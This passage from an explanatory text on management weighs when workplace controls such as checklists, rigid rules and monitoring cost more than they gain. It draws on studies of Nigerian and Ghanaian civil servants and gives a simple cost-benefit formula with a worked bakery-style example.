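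The first comparison changes both the surveillance and the message, so it can't separate resentment of being watched from annoyance at not knowing why. The second is harder to explain as resentment, because these workers had gained privacy. Perhaps some concluded that nobody would look at their work any more. They did not treat the privacy as a reward either, and said they would have preferred more money. Both comparisons cover a single day's work for a stranger, so they are weak evidence about a foreman and a worker who have known each other for years. Even so, an owner who drops a control can explain why with little effort.

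### Rules that leave no room for judgement

Controls can also do harm when everyone obeys them. Suppose the owner requires 40 nails in every crate. The worker knows that in dry timber 40 nails split the boards and 30 hold better, but he uses 40 because he would have to explain himself if an inspector counted 30. Every crate passes inspection, but the crates fall apart.

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, looked for this sort of effect in the Nigerian civil service. They combined independent engineers' assessments of progress on 4,700 public projects, 38% of which had never started, with a survey of management in the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. In the working-paper version, organisations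 that scored one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring had a 14% lower completion rate.

The study is observational, so an organisation may have monitored its officials closely because its projects kept failing, or given freedom to officials who were already good. Rasul and Rogger took the completion figures from engineers, so a manager who exaggerated in the survey could not also exaggerate the results. They also looked for evidence of why monitoring might hurt, and found that officials had several tasks and poorly targeted incentives, much as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Some of the incentives also depended on a superior's opinion, which gave officials a reason to work on influencing that opinion instead of on their tasks.

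They then repeated the exercise in Ghana. Rasul (2017) describes the replication as a check on whether the findings held up under different measures of management and output, and they did. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2018) reports the same opposite associations across 3,600 Ghanaian projects. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or to one survey's design, but failing projects could attract monitors in both countries. The experiment with purchasing officers in Punjab, where autonomy reduced prices, is better evidence that autonomy can cause improvement, though it covers a narrower kind of work.

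The Nigerian measure also combines incentives and monitoring, so an owner can't tell from it whether to cancel the inspections, the bonuses or both.

### Deciding whether to remove a control

Monitoring often works. Audits reduced theft from Indonesian roads, and back-checks were part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Friebel and colleagues list other field experiments in which monitoring helped, including those with airline captains and Kenyan public transport. In the road and factory cases, unlike the bakery, the people under inspection had a lot to gain from misconduct, and it left evidence that an outsider could measure. An owner can look for these two conditions.

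Friebel and colleagues offer a simple formula for the gain from removing a checklist:

c + θ − mpk.

The time the list takes is a loss of c, and the resentment it causes is a loss of θ. Without the list, a problem occurs and stays unsolved with probability p, causing a loss of k. The list would have caught that problem with probability m.

Suppose a weekly form takes $10 worth of a foreman's time and causes $15 worth of resentment. In one week in ten, something goes wrong that he wouldn't fix on his own and that costs $300, and the form catches it half the time. The form then saves $15 a week and costs $25, so the owner should drop it. If she counted only his time, she would keep it. In another workshop, where things go wrong one week in four, the form saves $37.50 a week and is worth keeping. Resentment is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it probably varies with the others.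 Friebel and colleagues suggest that pilots accept checklists because a mistake in the air can be so serious, while a shop assistant who has to sign to confirm a smile can see that little depends on it.

Before estimating anything, the owner should find out whether she can see the outcome another way. The bakery could drop its lists fairly safely because it could still detect trouble through sales figures and undercover shoppers. If she can measure only part of the outcome, as with the crates and the saw, she should first remove any bonus tied to that part. She may need to keep a rule that protects the rest.

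She should also ask whether the control prevents her subordinates from using something they know. It probably does if they keep asking for exceptions and checks show that they were right. Exceptions that nobody can check are not good evidence of this, as the case of the Udaipur nurses showed. New workers who know little may be learning the job from a checklist.

Then she has to consider the worst someone could do without the control. A shop assistant who doesn't smile costs the bakery little, but officials who can steal a quarter of a road budget will need auditors, even if honest officials find the audits insulting. Temptation can also grow after a control is removed. The bakery's lists mostly covered routine work, so the effect of removing them is poor evidence about controls on cash.

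A manager can learn whether a control coordinates work or only records it by asking who reads the form. The daily protocol, for example, coordinated work because the next shift needed it to know what had sold out. If she stops collecting a form in a few workshops and only the head office notices, it was probably just a record. A record can still be worth keeping if an auditor might need it, but a machine or an existing document can often supply the same facts without anyone having to sign for them.

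If the answers favour removal, she can ask the regional managers where they expect trouble and then, as the bakery did, drop the control in a random half of her workshops and explain why. She should judge the result by figures collected independently of the control, because removing it also ends the fault reports it produced. Ten months was long enough for the bakery to see changes in sales and resignations, but it would be far too short to test a control meant to prevent a fire. For a control of that kind, she should rely on what is already known about fires.
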